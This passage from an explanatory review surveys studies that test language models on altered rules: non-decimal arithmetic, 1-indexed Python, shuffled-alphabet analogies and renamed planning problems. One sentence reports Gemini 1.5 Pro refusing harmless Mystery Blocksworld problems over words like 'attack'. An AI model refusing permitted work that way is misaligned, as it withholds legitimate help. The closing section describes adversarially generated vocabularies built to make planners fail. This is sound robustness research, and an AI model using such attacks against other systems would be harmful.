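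Wu and colleagues also tried longer numbers. GPT-4's score fell from 98% on two-digit sums to 83% on four-digit sums in base 10, and from 39% to 15% in base 9. They took the slow decline in base 10 as a sign of memorized answers, because a longer sum is no harder to recall. However, accuracy will also decline slowly for any method that makes few mistakes per column. If GPT-4 gets 39% of two-digit sums right and errs independently in each column, it should get about 15% of four-digit sums right, as it did in base 9. In the other unusual bases, its scores fell faster than this. GPT-4 can also hardly have memorized the answers to most four-digit sums, because there are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers.

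### Python with indexing from 1

Python numbers the items in a list from 0. Wu and colleagues invented ThonPy, a version of Python that numbers them from 1, as MATLAB and R do. Index 4 of "qrstu" is "u" in Python and "t" in ThonPy. GPT-4 got 91% of such simple lookups right.

The main task used whole programs. One of them adds up the even numbers at indexes 1, 3, 5 and so on. Given the list [4, 88], it prints 88 in Python and 4 in ThonPy. On 113 test cases where the two languages give different outputs, GPT-4 scored 74% in Python and 25% in ThonPy.

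GPT-4 also wrote programs for HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Its score fell from 87% to 68% over the whole set, but from 83% to 41% on the 53 problems whose reference solution stops working in ThonPy. A model could solve the rest while ignoring the new rule, so the larger drop is more informative.

To translate ThonPy back into Python, the solver has to subtract 1 from positive indexes but leave negative indexes and dictionary lookups unchanged, which requires keeping track of what kind of object each variable holds. This auxiliary demand may account for part of the gap.

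### Logic with false premises

The logic task resembles the experiments on belief bias. In an example like those in the test, the premises are that all corgis are reptiles and all reptiles are plants, and the model has to determine whether they imply that all corgis are plants (they do). The prompt told the model not to use common sense or world knowledge.

Wu and colleagues took 81 problems from FOLIO, a collection of logic problems in everyday language, and rewrote the premises by hand to make them false. GPT-4 solved 80 of the original versions and 67 of the altered ones. But they had chosen problems where GPT-4 rated every premise as true and its belief about the conclusion matched the correct answer. GPT-4 could therefore have solved the original versions without using the premises. The 16-percentage-point gap is between problems where belief gives the right answer and problems where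 it often does not, so GPT-4's score on neutral content could lie anywhere between the two scores.

### Reasoning and reciting together

Scores on the original and altered tasks tended to rise and fall together. GPT-4 did worse on both versions when it had to add longer numbers or find more of the cards in a SET, and models that did well on the original tasks usually did well on the altered ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum. They also argue for continuing to use ordinary tests, since scores on these partly predict performance under changed rules.

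The correlation is weak evidence for a continuum, because longer sums are harder by almost any method. The scores on the altered versions are better evidence. GPT-4 scored above zero on them, which a program that only recited base-10 sums could not do, because Wu and colleagues excluded additions that have the same answer in base 10 and in the other base. But GPT-4 still scored lower than it did in base 10, whereas a program with a fully general method would show no gap if the versions were equally hard.

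The compass task was an exception to the correlation. GPT-4 beat PaLM-2 98% to 84% on the original version, but after a 180-degree rotation PaLM-2 scored 91% and GPT-4 scored 9%. Wu and colleagues suggest that the two models had seen different conventions in training. The vertical axis points up in some plotting programs and down in others, so neither convention is unusual in code.

### Limits of the comparison

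Wu and colleagues list several reasons why the gaps may be misleading. The two versions may differ in difficulty, since base 11 has an extra digit to handle and sums in base 9 are longer on average. The choice of additions also biases the comparison slightly, because it excludes sums with the same answer in both bases. This removes every base-8 and base-9 sum without a carry, whereas about a quarter of random two-digit sums in base 10 need no carry.

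The melody task may require an extra step in keys other than C major. A musician who remembers a tune as positions in a scale can name its notes in any key, but one who remembers it in C major has to recall each note and then transpose it. Wu and colleagues reply that having to go through C major may itself show that a model is tied to the usual key. The extra step also probably doesn't explain the whole gap. GPT-4 named 64% of the notes correctly in C major and 45% in other keys. If it had transposed notes as reliably as it named notes of the new scales (94%), it would have scored about 61% in the other keys.

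The gaps may also be too small, because training data probably includes some of the changed worlds, such as drawings of rotated objects. In other tasks, a model may be able to undo the change. If a logic problem about dogs is rewritten to be about headphones, the model can replace headphones with dogs and recall the original answer, which is a case of re-identification.

Wu and colleagues did not test people. They suppose that people can adapt to the new rules given enough time, though they may do worse under time pressure. Without human scores on the same items, it is hard to tell how much of each gap comes from the models' training and how much from the altered version being harder for anyone.

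Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Counterfactuals*, object to the name "counterfactual task". In the theory of causation, a counterfactual question asks how an observed case would have turned out if something had been different, so the solver must first infer whatever was hidden in that case. One of their programs draws a hidden whole number *r* from 2 to 8. If the input *x* is 15 or less, it returns *r* − *x*. For larger inputs, it returns *x* + *r* when *r* is below 5 and *r* × *x* otherwise. If *x* was 10 and the program returned −4, then *r* was 6, and an input of 20 would have given 120. In base-9 addition, nothing is hidden, so the solver only has to apply the stated rule. A model that does well on Wu's tasks may therefore not do well on counterfactual questions in the causal sense. The accuracy of models such as o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet dropped by 25 to 40% when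 *r* was hidden.

### Swapped functions and flipped labels

Two other studies from 2023 gave models a rule in the prompt that conflicts with a pattern learned in training, and their results differ on whether larger models do better.

In *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023) tested language models on Python code that swaps the names of two built-in functions. After the line `len, print = print, len`, for example, `print` returns a length and `len` displays text, so a programmer must write `len(print(x))` to display the length of *x*. The researchers took 1,000 real functions from GitHub, added a swap to each, and compared the probabilities that models gave to the correct code and to code that ignores the swap.

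Every model preferred the wrong code every time. In the GPT-3 and OPT families, larger models usually preferred it more strongly. Miceli-Barone and colleagues then asked chat models to pick the correct program from the two. The Claude models were right 10–18% of the time, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were right less than 4% of the time. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time, so the usual meanings of the names were misleading the models.

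Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, studied *in-context learning*, in which a model works out a task from examples in its prompt. In one experiment, they flipped the labels in the examples, so that positive film reviews were labelled "negative" and vice versa. The researchers still scored answers against the usual labels, so a model that followed the examples perfectly would score zero. Small models largely ignored the flip. The score of text-davinci-002, an early OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it gave the flipped label 77.5% of the time, only about 13 points below its accuracy with the usual labels in the prompt.

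Another test replaced the labels with unrelated words such as "foo" and "bar", which give no hint about the answer. Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. Larger models were therefore better both at overriding a prior and at working without one. Even so, *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that LLaMA and Falcon models usually did significantly worse with flipped labels than with standard ones.

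The amount of evidence in the prompt may explain why larger models did better in one study and worse in the other. Wei and colleagues gave 16 examples for each label, while Miceli-Barone and colleagues stated the swap in a single line. GPT-4's improvement in base 9 after 16 worked examples fits this explanation, though nobody systematically varied the number of examples in the swap test. *Instruction tuning*, which is further training on following requests, hurt performance in both studies. It made PaLM models less likely to follow flipped labels, and the instruction-tuned versions of GPT-3 did worse on swapped functions than the originals.

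### Newer models

Wu's scores are more than three years old, and none of the four models was a reasoning model. Like-for-like reruns with reasoning models are hard to find. The closest appears to be *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which tested seven newer models on Wu's arithmetic items. GPT-5 scored 83 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 65 on F1, which penalises both missing and superfluous parts of an answer. But the prompts included the correct results of earlier steps in the analysis, and there are no matching scores for base 10, so the study gives no score gap to compare with GPT-4's.

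Tests with other items suggest that models still had trouble with changed rules in 2025. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), two small models trained with reinforcement learning scored 75% and 64% on ordinary problems, but 41% and 36% on problems whose rules contradict fact.

Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, tested eleven leading models on a small C-like programming language. The prompt contained formal rules for what each symbol does, and the model had to predict the final values of a program's variables. In one altered version, familiar operators traded meanings, so that "+" subtracted and "−" added. In another, letters from the rare Caucasian Albanian script replaced the operators and keywords.

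Scores reached 90% under the standard rules but fell by as much as 40 to 60 points when the rules changed and the programs were more complex, so the drop reflects both changes. The rare letters also lengthen the median human-written program from 81 tokens to 142. Swapping the operators leaves the length unchanged, which makes it the cleaner test of whether a model follows the rule it is given.

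## Letter-string analogies in a shuffled alphabet

Rearranging the alphabet is another way to change a rule. In 2023, this method started a dispute over what a lower score on an altered test means. Two research teams found that GPT models did much worse when the alphabet was in an unfamiliar order, and concluded that the models' skill at analogies depended on familiar sequences. The psychologists who had first reported that skill replied that the new items were hard because they required counting.

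### The claim about GPT-3

Douglas Hofstadter introduced letter-string analogies in the 1980s as a simple setting for studying how people make analogies. For example, if "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", what should "i j k l" change to? Most people answer "i j k m", because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. Someone who reads the change as "replace the last letter with e" will answer "i j k e", which also fits the example. Researchers usually count only the more abstract answer, "i j k m", as correct.

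Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave such problems to GPT-3 and to 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. GPT-3 received no training on the task and no solved examples. Its odds of answering correctly were 1.76 times those of the students, and the problem types that students found hard tended to be hard for GPT-3 too. Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had acquired a general ability to solve analogy problems.

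### A new order for the letters

Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that GPT-3 might have been trained on similar problems, since several web pages discuss them. They shuffled all 26 letters of the alphabet and stated the new order, which begins "x y l k w b f z t n j r", at the start of the prompt.

Because w comes after k in the shuffled alphabet, "x y l k" becomes "x y l w". To change "b f z t" in the same way, the solver replaces t with the next letter in that alphabet, giving "b f z n". Hodel and West also increased the step from one place to two, which they called an interval of 2. Then "x y l k" becomes "x y l b", and "b f z t" becomes "b f z j".

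There are six types of change. The table shows an example of each in the usual alphabet and in the shuffled one:

| Type | Usual alphabet | Shuffled, interval 1 | Shuffled, interval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the sequence | a b c d → a b c d e | x y l k → x y l k w | x y l k → x y l k b |
| Successor | a b c d → a b c e | x y l k → x y l w | x y l k → x y l b |
| Predecessor | b c d e → a c d e | y l k w → x l k w | l k w b → x k w b |
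| Remove a repeated letter | a b b c d e → a b c d e | x y y l k w → x y l k w | x l l w f t → x l w f t |
| Fix the sequence | a b c w e → a b c d e | x y l i w → x y l k w | x l w r t → x l w f t |
| Sort | a d c b e → a b c d e | x k l y w → x y l k w | x l f w t → x l w f t |

With the shuffled alphabet and an interval of 2, GPT-3 got less than 10% right on four of the six problem types. It did about as well as before on removing a repeated letter and on sorting, where the answer contains only letters already in the string. A group of 121 students at the University of Washington did about as well on the new problems as on the originals, although Webb had predicted that people would struggle with them too.

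In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) varied how much they shuffled the alphabet, moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters. They also built two alphabets out of symbols. They took the ideas of a counterfactual task and a comprehension check from Wu and colleagues. Averaged over all the alphabets, including the usual one, their 136 participants got 75% right, compared with 49% for GPT-3, 45% for GPT-4 and 35% for GPT-3.5. People's scores stayed roughly level across alphabets, but the models' scores fell when letters moved and fell sharply again with symbols.

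GPT-4 passed the comprehension checks. Given a shuffled alphabet and one of its letters, it named the next letter at least 99% of the time and the previous letter at least 93% of the time. The models made different mistakes from people. In a sample of wrong answers that Lewis and Mitchell read, 39% of the human ones followed another rule that fitted the example, such as "replace the last letter with e", compared with 22% of GPT-4's and 6% of GPT-3's.

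### The reply that the task requires counting

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, answered both teams. They argued that a solver has to convert letters into positions in the new alphabet, and that language models are bad at counting the items in a list. In symbols, let σ(*i*) be the letter in position *i*. The letter *d* places after a letter *L* is then

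σ(σ⁻¹(*L*) + *d*),

where σ⁻¹ gives a letter's position. In the example, k is in position 4 and w in position 5, so *d* is 1. Since t is in position 9, the answer is the letter in position 10, which is n. In the usual alphabet, a model may have learned from countless texts that e follows d, so it never has to work out a position.

On this view, counting is an auxiliary demand, and a model could fail the altered version even if it understood the analogy. Webb and colleagues tested this with a version of GPT-4 that could count by writing and running code. They did not tell it to use code or what to look for. On one problem, "q a h v" became "q a h m". GPT-4 wrote a short program to look up the letters' positions in the shuffled alphabet, found that the last one had risen from 15 to 17 (Python counts from 0), and moved the last letter of the new string by two places.

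Ninety-nine online participants solved six problems each at interval 1, and another 97 did the same at interval 2. GPT-4 without code answered 300 problems at each interval. GPT-4 with code answered only 60 at each, because the researchers had to read its long responses themselves. People outperformed GPT-4 without code (*P* = 8.9 × 10⁻¹³) but did not differ significantly from GPT-4 with code (*P* = 0.496).

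In the preprint, GPT-4 without code had to answer immediately, while GPT-4 with code usually reasoned at length first, so the improvement might have come from the reasoning. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) addressed this when they published the work in *PNAS Nexus* under the same title. A chain of thought alone helped GPT-4 somewhat (*P* = 0.004), but it still did worse than both people and GPT-4 with code. When they told the code version not to run any code, it scored 22.5%, about the same as ordinary GPT-4 (21.7%). Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from the code. In this version of the analysis, GPT-4 with code did not differ significantly from people (*P* = 0.92).

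A high *P* value does not show that two groups are equally good, especially with so few problems. At 60 problems per interval, the margin of error on GPT-4's score is about 13 percentage points either way. The average also hides large differences between types of problem. These are the numbers of correct answers out of ten, worked out from the errors that Webb and colleagues list in the preprint:

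| GPT-4 with code | Interval 1 | Interval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the sequence | 10 | 1 |
| Successor | 10 | 9 |
| Predecessor | 8 | 8 |
| Remove a repeated letter | 9 | 9 |
| Fix the sequence | 0 | 0 |
| Sort | 3 | 3 |
| All types | 40 of 60 | 30 of 60 |

The single correct answer on extending a sequence at interval 2 supports the counting explanation. GPT-4 used code to measure the step in the example for that answer and got it right. In the nine failures, it did not use code for this and wrongly took the step to be one place.

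GPT-4's failure to fix sequences is harder to explain this way, because it got all 20 problems wrong even though it could count. But 16 of its answers followed another valid rule. For example, if "x y l i w" becomes "x y l k w", a solver may conclude that the fourth letter should always become k. Some of these answers were therefore wrong only because the researchers accepted a different rule.

### What counts as an auxiliary demand

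The idea of an auxiliary demand comes from research on children, who may fail a test because they misunderstand the question or cannot hold all of it in memory. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, distinguish such demands from ordinary difficulty. Using larger numbers in an arithmetic test makes the arithmetic itself harder, while turning the same sums into word problems also requires reading.

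Hu and Frank measured the effect of these demands in 13 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. One of their tests used number puzzles that Webb's team had designed, called digit matrices, in which the solver completes a three-by-three grid. In the demanding version, the model had to write the missing digits. In the easier version, the researchers checked whether it gave the correct answer a higher probability than the other options on a list. If *p* is the accuracy when choosing and *q* the accuracy when writing, the *demand gap* is

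ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) − ln(*q* / (1 − *q*)).

The gap was generally larger in smaller models, and a similar pattern appeared in tests of word prediction and grammar. An auxiliary demand can therefore make a weak model look weaker than it is, and make a stronger model appear to have gained an ability that the weaker one partly had. Guessing may explain some of the pattern in the number puzzles, though, because a model that understands nothing will sometimes choose the right option from a list but will almost never write the right digits by chance.

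Hu and Frank could treat writing an answer as an extra demand because few people would call it part of analogical reasoning. In the letter problems, the two sides disagree about what counts as part of that reasoning. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, argue that a solver only has to understand what "next" and "previous" mean in the new alphabet, and does not have to know that b is the sixth letter. They created the altered versions to test that understanding. Mitchell and Hofstadter, who worked together on the original problems, had written that these "should not depend on arithmetical facts about letters".

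They are right about interval 1, where a person can find t in the list and read off the letter beside it without counting. At interval 2, some counting is hard to avoid, even if only to two. Webb's participants did worse at interval 2, scoring 51.5%, although Hodel and West's students had done well. This may be because Hodel and West gave their students a practice problem in the shuffled alphabet, while Webb's practice problem did not use one.

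GPT-4 could almost always name the next letter, but when Webb and colleagues asked it how far apart two letters were, for distances of up to two places in either direction, it was right only 10.8% of the time. To solve an analogy at interval 1, a model needs both skills, because it has to recognise from the example that w is one place after k and then apply the same step to t. The comprehension check tests only the second skill. Webb and colleagues treat GPT-4's trouble with the first as poor counting. But recognising how two things are related is also central to making an analogy, so one could just as well describe the same failure as a failure of analogical reasoning.

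The code experiment cannot distinguish between these descriptions. Once GPT-4 has used code to replace the letters with their positions, the problem reads "1 2 3 4 becomes 1 2 3 5, so what does 6 7 8 9 become?" The code does the counting, but it also turns an unfamiliar sequence into a familiar one. It would therefore help both a model that could reason about any sequence but not count and a model that could handle only familiar sequences.

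Webb and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that people also solve new problems by restating them in familiar terms, and that GPT-4 found the restatement without help. This is a good reason to credit the model and code together with solving the problems, but it is less convincing as evidence that GPT-4 without code had the ability and lacked only a way to count. A better test, which none of these studies tried, would remove the counting but keep the sequence unfamiliar, for instance by listing the alphabet as pairs in random order ("t is followed by n", "k is followed by w").

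Counting also cannot explain another result in Lewis and Mitchell's paper. In the original digit matrices, the missing cell is always at the bottom right. When Lewis and Mitchell put it in a random position, GPT-4's score fell from 81% to 48%, while people's scores rose slightly, from 72% to 77%. GPT-4 could locate the missing cell in all nine positions, at least in a simple matrix. Replacing the digits with symbols hardly affected GPT-4, which scored 79%, but for this test Lewis and Mitchell left out the puzzles in which digits increase or decrease, because the symbols had no order.

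### Children, adults and invented symbols

Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, gave simpler letter problems to 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four models. Each problem came in the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and an invented sequence of twelve keyboard symbols beginning "* @ % !". The children in this Dutch school did not know Greek letters, and the researchers called them a secret code. These are the percentages of correct answers:

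| | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

GPT-4o beat the children by 23 points on the Latin-alphabet problems but trailed them by 19 on the symbol problems. The children's scores show that the symbol problems were not much harder, at least for people.

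Stevenson and colleagues then tested the simpler skills separately. Claude 3.5 could name the letters or symbols before and after a given one about equally well in all three sequences, but its analogy score was 22 points lower with symbols than with the Latin alphabet. An inability to find neighbouring symbols therefore does not explain Claude's drop. Llama 3.1 had trouble with symbols in both tests, so this inability could still explain its trouble with the analogies. All four models had no difficulty with rules that only repeat a symbol, which require no knowledge of the order. GPT-3 had also been able to remove a repeated letter in the shuffled alphabet.

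The conditions were less equal than they appear in the table. The models could write at most ten tokens per answer, which left no room for reasoning, while the children and adults could think before they replied. But the models had seen a solved example that people had not, and the researchers chose the best of five wordings of the question for the models.

### The same alphabet three years later

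The shuffled alphabet was useful because models were unlikely to have seen it, but that became less certain once Hodel and West put it online in August 2023. The GPT-4 in Webb's experiment had training data up to December 2023, so Webb and colleagues checked for contamination. They gave GPT-4 with code a new random alphabet, and its scores hardly changed (*P* = 0.52). They also tested an older GPT-4 without code, whose data ended in April 2023, and it did about as badly as the newer one.

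Webb and colleagues also argued that GPT-4 could not have copied its explanations and programs, because the public problem set contained only problems. This argument no longer works for newer models, because they posted GPT-4's complete responses online, where anyone collecting training data can find the shuffled alphabet together with worked solutions.

Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, ran Webb's test on five newer models. Each model answered 1,200 problems, 600 at each interval. The human score comes from Webb's earlier study:

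| | Interval 1 | Interval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.17% | 97.33% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.50% | 85.33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.67% | 76.00% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.33% | 62.67% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.67% | 29.50% |
| People (earlier study) | – | 51.5% |

GPT-5.4 scored 99.17%. It solved 98% of the interval-1 problems that involved fixing a sequence, all of which GPT-4 with code had failed. Even on its low-effort setting, it scored 89.33% at interval 1. Long and colleagues did not test the usual alphabet, but GPT-5.4 could have scored at most 0.83 points higher there. GPT-4's difficulty with these problems is therefore no longer a general limit of language models.

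The other models' averages are harder to interpret. At interval 2, Qwen3.8-27B got 3% of the sequence-fixing problems right but averaged about 75% on the other five types. Long and colleagues accepted only the intended answer, so a model that consistently used another valid rule would score close to zero on that type, much as GPT-4 with code did.

The results also do not show how GPT-5.4 succeeded. Long and colleagues do not state whether the models could run code, which separated success from failure in Webb's experiment. Every problem also used the alphabet that Hodel and West had published three years earlier. A model may have learned that alphabet's order as it learned the usual one, which would make the problems less able to separate reasoning from recall. GLM-5.3's scores show that publication does not guarantee success, but it may still have helped GPT-5.4.

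Long and colleagues acknowledge that one alphabet is not enough. Evaluators can easily fix this by drawing a new alphabet for every run, since there are about 4 × 10²⁶ ways to order 26 letters. Comparing a model's scores on the published alphabet and a new one would also show how much it gains from having seen the published one. But a model could still benefit from practice on this type of puzzle, because if it has learned from published solutions to look up each letter's position, it can do the same in any order.

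## Planning problems with every name replaced

Solving a letter-string analogy requires working out the rule from an example, but a planning prompt states every rule in full, so the solver does not need to know what the names mean. Researchers can therefore replace all the names and still check each answer with a program. In 2023, GPT-4 solved none of 600 small problems with random names. By 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro could solve 231 of 360 harder ones.

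### How a planning problem works

A planning problem consists of some objects, a starting state, the available actions and a goal. A state is a set of facts, such as "block b is clear". As Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues explain in *PlanBench* (2022), a widely used test of planning, each action has *preconditions*, the facts that must be true before it is taken, and *effects*, the facts it makes true or false. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to one where the goal is true.

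Let *s* be the current set of facts and pre(*a*) the preconditions of an action *a*. The action is possible if pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*, and it leads to the state

*s*′ = (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*),

where del(*a*) contains the facts that the action makes false and add(*a*) the facts that it makes true. Suppose the hand holds block a, and block b is clear and on the table. Stacking a on b removes the facts "the hand holds a" and "b is clear". It adds "the hand is empty", "a is clear" and "a is on b". Block b is still on the table.

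This table gives the action "stack" in the three vocabularies that Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati used in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), with each random string again cut to four characters:

| | Plain | Misleading | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | stack x on y | overcome x from y | j4gv x y |
| Preconditions | the hand holds x; y is clear | pain x; province y | a46z x; tv30 y |
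| Becomes true | the hand is empty; x is clear; x is on y | harmony; province x; x craves y | cql4; tv30 x; b6e9 x y |
| Becomes false | the hand holds x; y is clear | pain x; province y | a46z x; tv30 y |

Researchers call the version with misleading words *Mystery Blocksworld*.

A classical planner searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. At each step, it checks whether an action's preconditions are in the current set of facts and then updates the set. Consistent renaming does not change the results of these checks. Fast Downward, a well-known planner, solved all 600 problems in each vocabulary, taking about 0.27 seconds per problem.

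### From GPT-4 to o1

The 600 problems have three to five blocks, and the shortest solutions take between 2 and 16 steps. These are the numbers that different models solved in 2023 and 2024:

| Solved out of 600 | Plain | Misleading | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 210 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-4, one worked example | 206 | 26 | 12 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 356 | 0 | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 376 | 5 | – |
| o1-preview | 587 | 317 | 224 |

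Valmeekam and colleagues (2023) concluded that GPT-4's successes on the plain problems probably came from pattern matching, because reasoning "should be robust to name change". They also gave GPT-4's plans to LPG, a planner that starts from a draft and repairs its mistakes. LPG needed an average of 8.9 search steps when it started from GPT-4's plans for plain problems, compared with 15.8 when it started from nothing. With GPT-4's plans for renamed problems, it needed 16.1. GPT-4's failed plans were therefore often partly right when the names were familiar, but no help to LPG when the names were misleading.

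These results show that GPT-4's success depended on the names. They are weaker evidence that it could not reason about the renamed problems at all, because a plan with one wrong step counts as a complete failure. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete about 43% of eight-step plans, but at 60% per step it will complete fewer than 2%. GPT-4 solved 54 problems with misleading names when the worked example tracked the state before and after every action, compared with 26 with an ordinary example. People would probably find the renamed problems harder too, but Valmeekam and colleagues tested participants only on the problems with ordinary names, and 39 of 50 found a valid plan.

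Over the next year, models got much better at the plain problems but not at the renamed ones. Llama 3.1 405B solved 376 plain problems and only 5 with misleading names. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, found that models that did well on the original tasks usually also did well on versions with changed rules.

OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, was the first to make real progress. It solved 53% of the problems with misleading names and 37% of those with random names. Valmeekam and colleagues made up new random strings for this test, in case the older disguise had appeared in training data. They also changed the format of the prompt, so the names alone may not explain why the random version was harder than the misleading one. The model took an average of 40 seconds on plain problems, 83 seconds on those with misleading names and 111 seconds on those with random names.

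Renaming also made o1-preview worse at recognising when a goal is impossible. It identified 27% of impossible problems with plain names and 16% with random names. With random names, it also wrongly called 11.5% of solvable problems impossible, a mistake it never made with plain names. Even with plain names, it solved only 24% of a set of longer problems that required at least 20 steps.

### Larger problems in eight domains

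Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave newer models a much harder test. They posted the study in November 2025 and revised it in 2026. It uses eight *domains*, or families of problems with the same actions, from the 2023 International Planning Competition:

- Blocksworld
- Childsnack (making sandwiches for children, some with allergies)
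- Floortile (robots painting a pattern on a floor)
- Miconic (running a lift)
- Rovers (collecting samples and images on another planet)
- Sokoban (pushing boxes onto target squares)
- Spanner (collecting spanners to tighten nuts)
- Transport (delivering packages)

Corrêa and colleagues generated 45 new problems in each domain, so that models could not have seen them in training. Some of the Blocksworld problems have hundreds of blocks, and one planner's solutions run to more than 1,000 steps. The models received each problem in PDDL, the formal language that planners use, along with solved examples from two other domains. They had one attempt per problem and could not use tools. A program called VAL checked whether each plan was valid. For the altered version, the researchers replaced the names of all actions, facts and objects with random strings.

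| Solved out of 360 | Plain | Random | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 14 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 64 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 | 0 |

Scorpion Maidu was the strongest of the three planners compared, each of which had 30 minutes per problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more problems than Scorpion Maidu with plain names and almost as many with random names. GPT-4.1 solved 20 problems with plain names and none with random names, so its small drop is not evidence of robustness.

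Random names also made Gemini 3.1 Pro write substantially more reasoning tokens, which the scores don't measure, and it sometimes reached its limit of 65,536. It solved 14 fewer problems despite the extra reasoning, and the drop might have been larger with a lower limit.

### Recognising the problem behind the strings

A model can also cope with random names by recognising the problem from its structure. Corrêa and colleagues read the reasoning of Gemini 3.1 Pro and found that it consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport despite the random strings. For example, it recognised Sokoban from the rules for pushing things around a grid. It never identified Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner. (Re-identification can also happen with scientific data, when a model recognises a published biological study whose variable names are hidden.)

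Recognising the domain could suggest a method to Gemini but not the answers, because the problems were new. In Blocksworld, Gemini often used the well-known strategy of putting every block on the table and then building the goal arrangement.

Adding up the results by domain gives a rough test of how much recognition helped:

| Solved out of 180, plain → random | Four domains that Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised | Four that it did not |
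|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 104 → 97 | 141 → 134 |
| GPT-5 | 73 → 43 | 132 → 109 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50 → 12 | 107 → 81 |

Gemini solved seven fewer problems in each group when random strings replaced the names. If it had solved the renamed problems mainly by recognising familiar domains, it should have lost more where it had nothing to recognise, but it still solved 134 of those 180 problems. Corrêa and colleagues reasonably conclude that recall of familiar domains cannot explain all of its ability.

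Recognition may still have helped Gemini, despite its equal losses in the two groups of domains. GPT-5 lost 30 problems in the four domains that Gemini recognised and 23 in the others, although it had originally solved far fewer problems in the first group. DeepSeek-R1 lost 38 and 26. Familiar names may therefore matter more in those four domains, and Gemini might have lost more problems there if it had not recognised them. Corrêa and colleagues inspected only the reasoning of Gemini models, so it is also possible that GPT-5 recognised the same domains without benefiting.

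The written reasoning may not reveal everything either, because a model can apply a routine it learned from lift problems without writing that the problem is about a lift. And with one attempt per problem, small differences may be due to chance. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more Transport problems with random names than with plain ones, though there is no obvious reason random names would help.

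### Which names do the most harm

Whether misleading words or random strings are harder varies. GPT-4, when given a worked example, solved more problems with misleading words than with random strings, and so did o1-preview. But in the study of game rules described earlier, ordinary dictionary words were harder than random strings.

Some sets of misleading words make planning puzzles much harder than others do. Kharlapenko and colleagues gave QwQ-32B the same 300 four-block puzzles in 15 altered vocabularies. The model solved 96% of them with plain names, but only 5% to 47% with altered names, depending on the vocabulary. It did worst when the new words suggested actions that undo each other, such as "plant" and "harvest", or belonged to one theme, such as gardening or a court case. It did better when the words were unrelated. The researchers suggest that connected words make it harder for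 the model to set aside their usual meanings.

They also looked for signs of this in the model's activations. For each action, they averaged the activations at the places where its name appeared and subtracted the average over all the actions, which gave a direction representing what sets that action apart. As QwQ reasoned, the directions for the same action in different vocabularies became more alike, and their similarity levelled off after about 7,000 tokens. "Attack" and its counterparts in other vocabularies came to have similar representations because they all stand for "pick up".

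Kharlapenko and colleagues then averaged these directions across vocabularies and mixed them into the model's activations early in new attempts. Accuracy rose by up to 10 percentage points for some vocabularies but by much less on average. Even random noise helped in the early layers, which suggests that the words' usual meanings had been interfering.

QwQ's base model, which was not trained in long reasoning, adapted in much the same way when it read QwQ's reasoning. Reasoning models may therefore do better on renamed problems partly because they write enough text for this adaptation to happen. QwQ wrote an average of about 3,600 tokens on plain problems and 16,200 on problems with the original misleading names.

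Misleading words can also cause failures unrelated to planning. Mystery Blocksworld problems are full of words such as "attack" and "pain". When Valmeekam and colleagues tried to test Gemini 1.5 Pro on them in 2024, the model refused to answer, and its safety system flagged the exchange as possibly dangerous.

Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, searched for the most harmful names they could find. They trained a small language model to invent vocabularies, rewarding it mainly when a reasoning model, DeepSeek-V3.2, failed to solve a problem written in them. A conventional solver checked that each problem was still solvable. The researchers then tested other models on Blocksworld and two simple tasks in a small grid. In one, the planner has to fetch a key and unlock a door, and in the other it has to reach a particular object.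 These are the percentages solved when the model received only the problem, with no examples or feedback:

| | Original names | Random English words | Names trained to cause failure |
|---|---|---|---|
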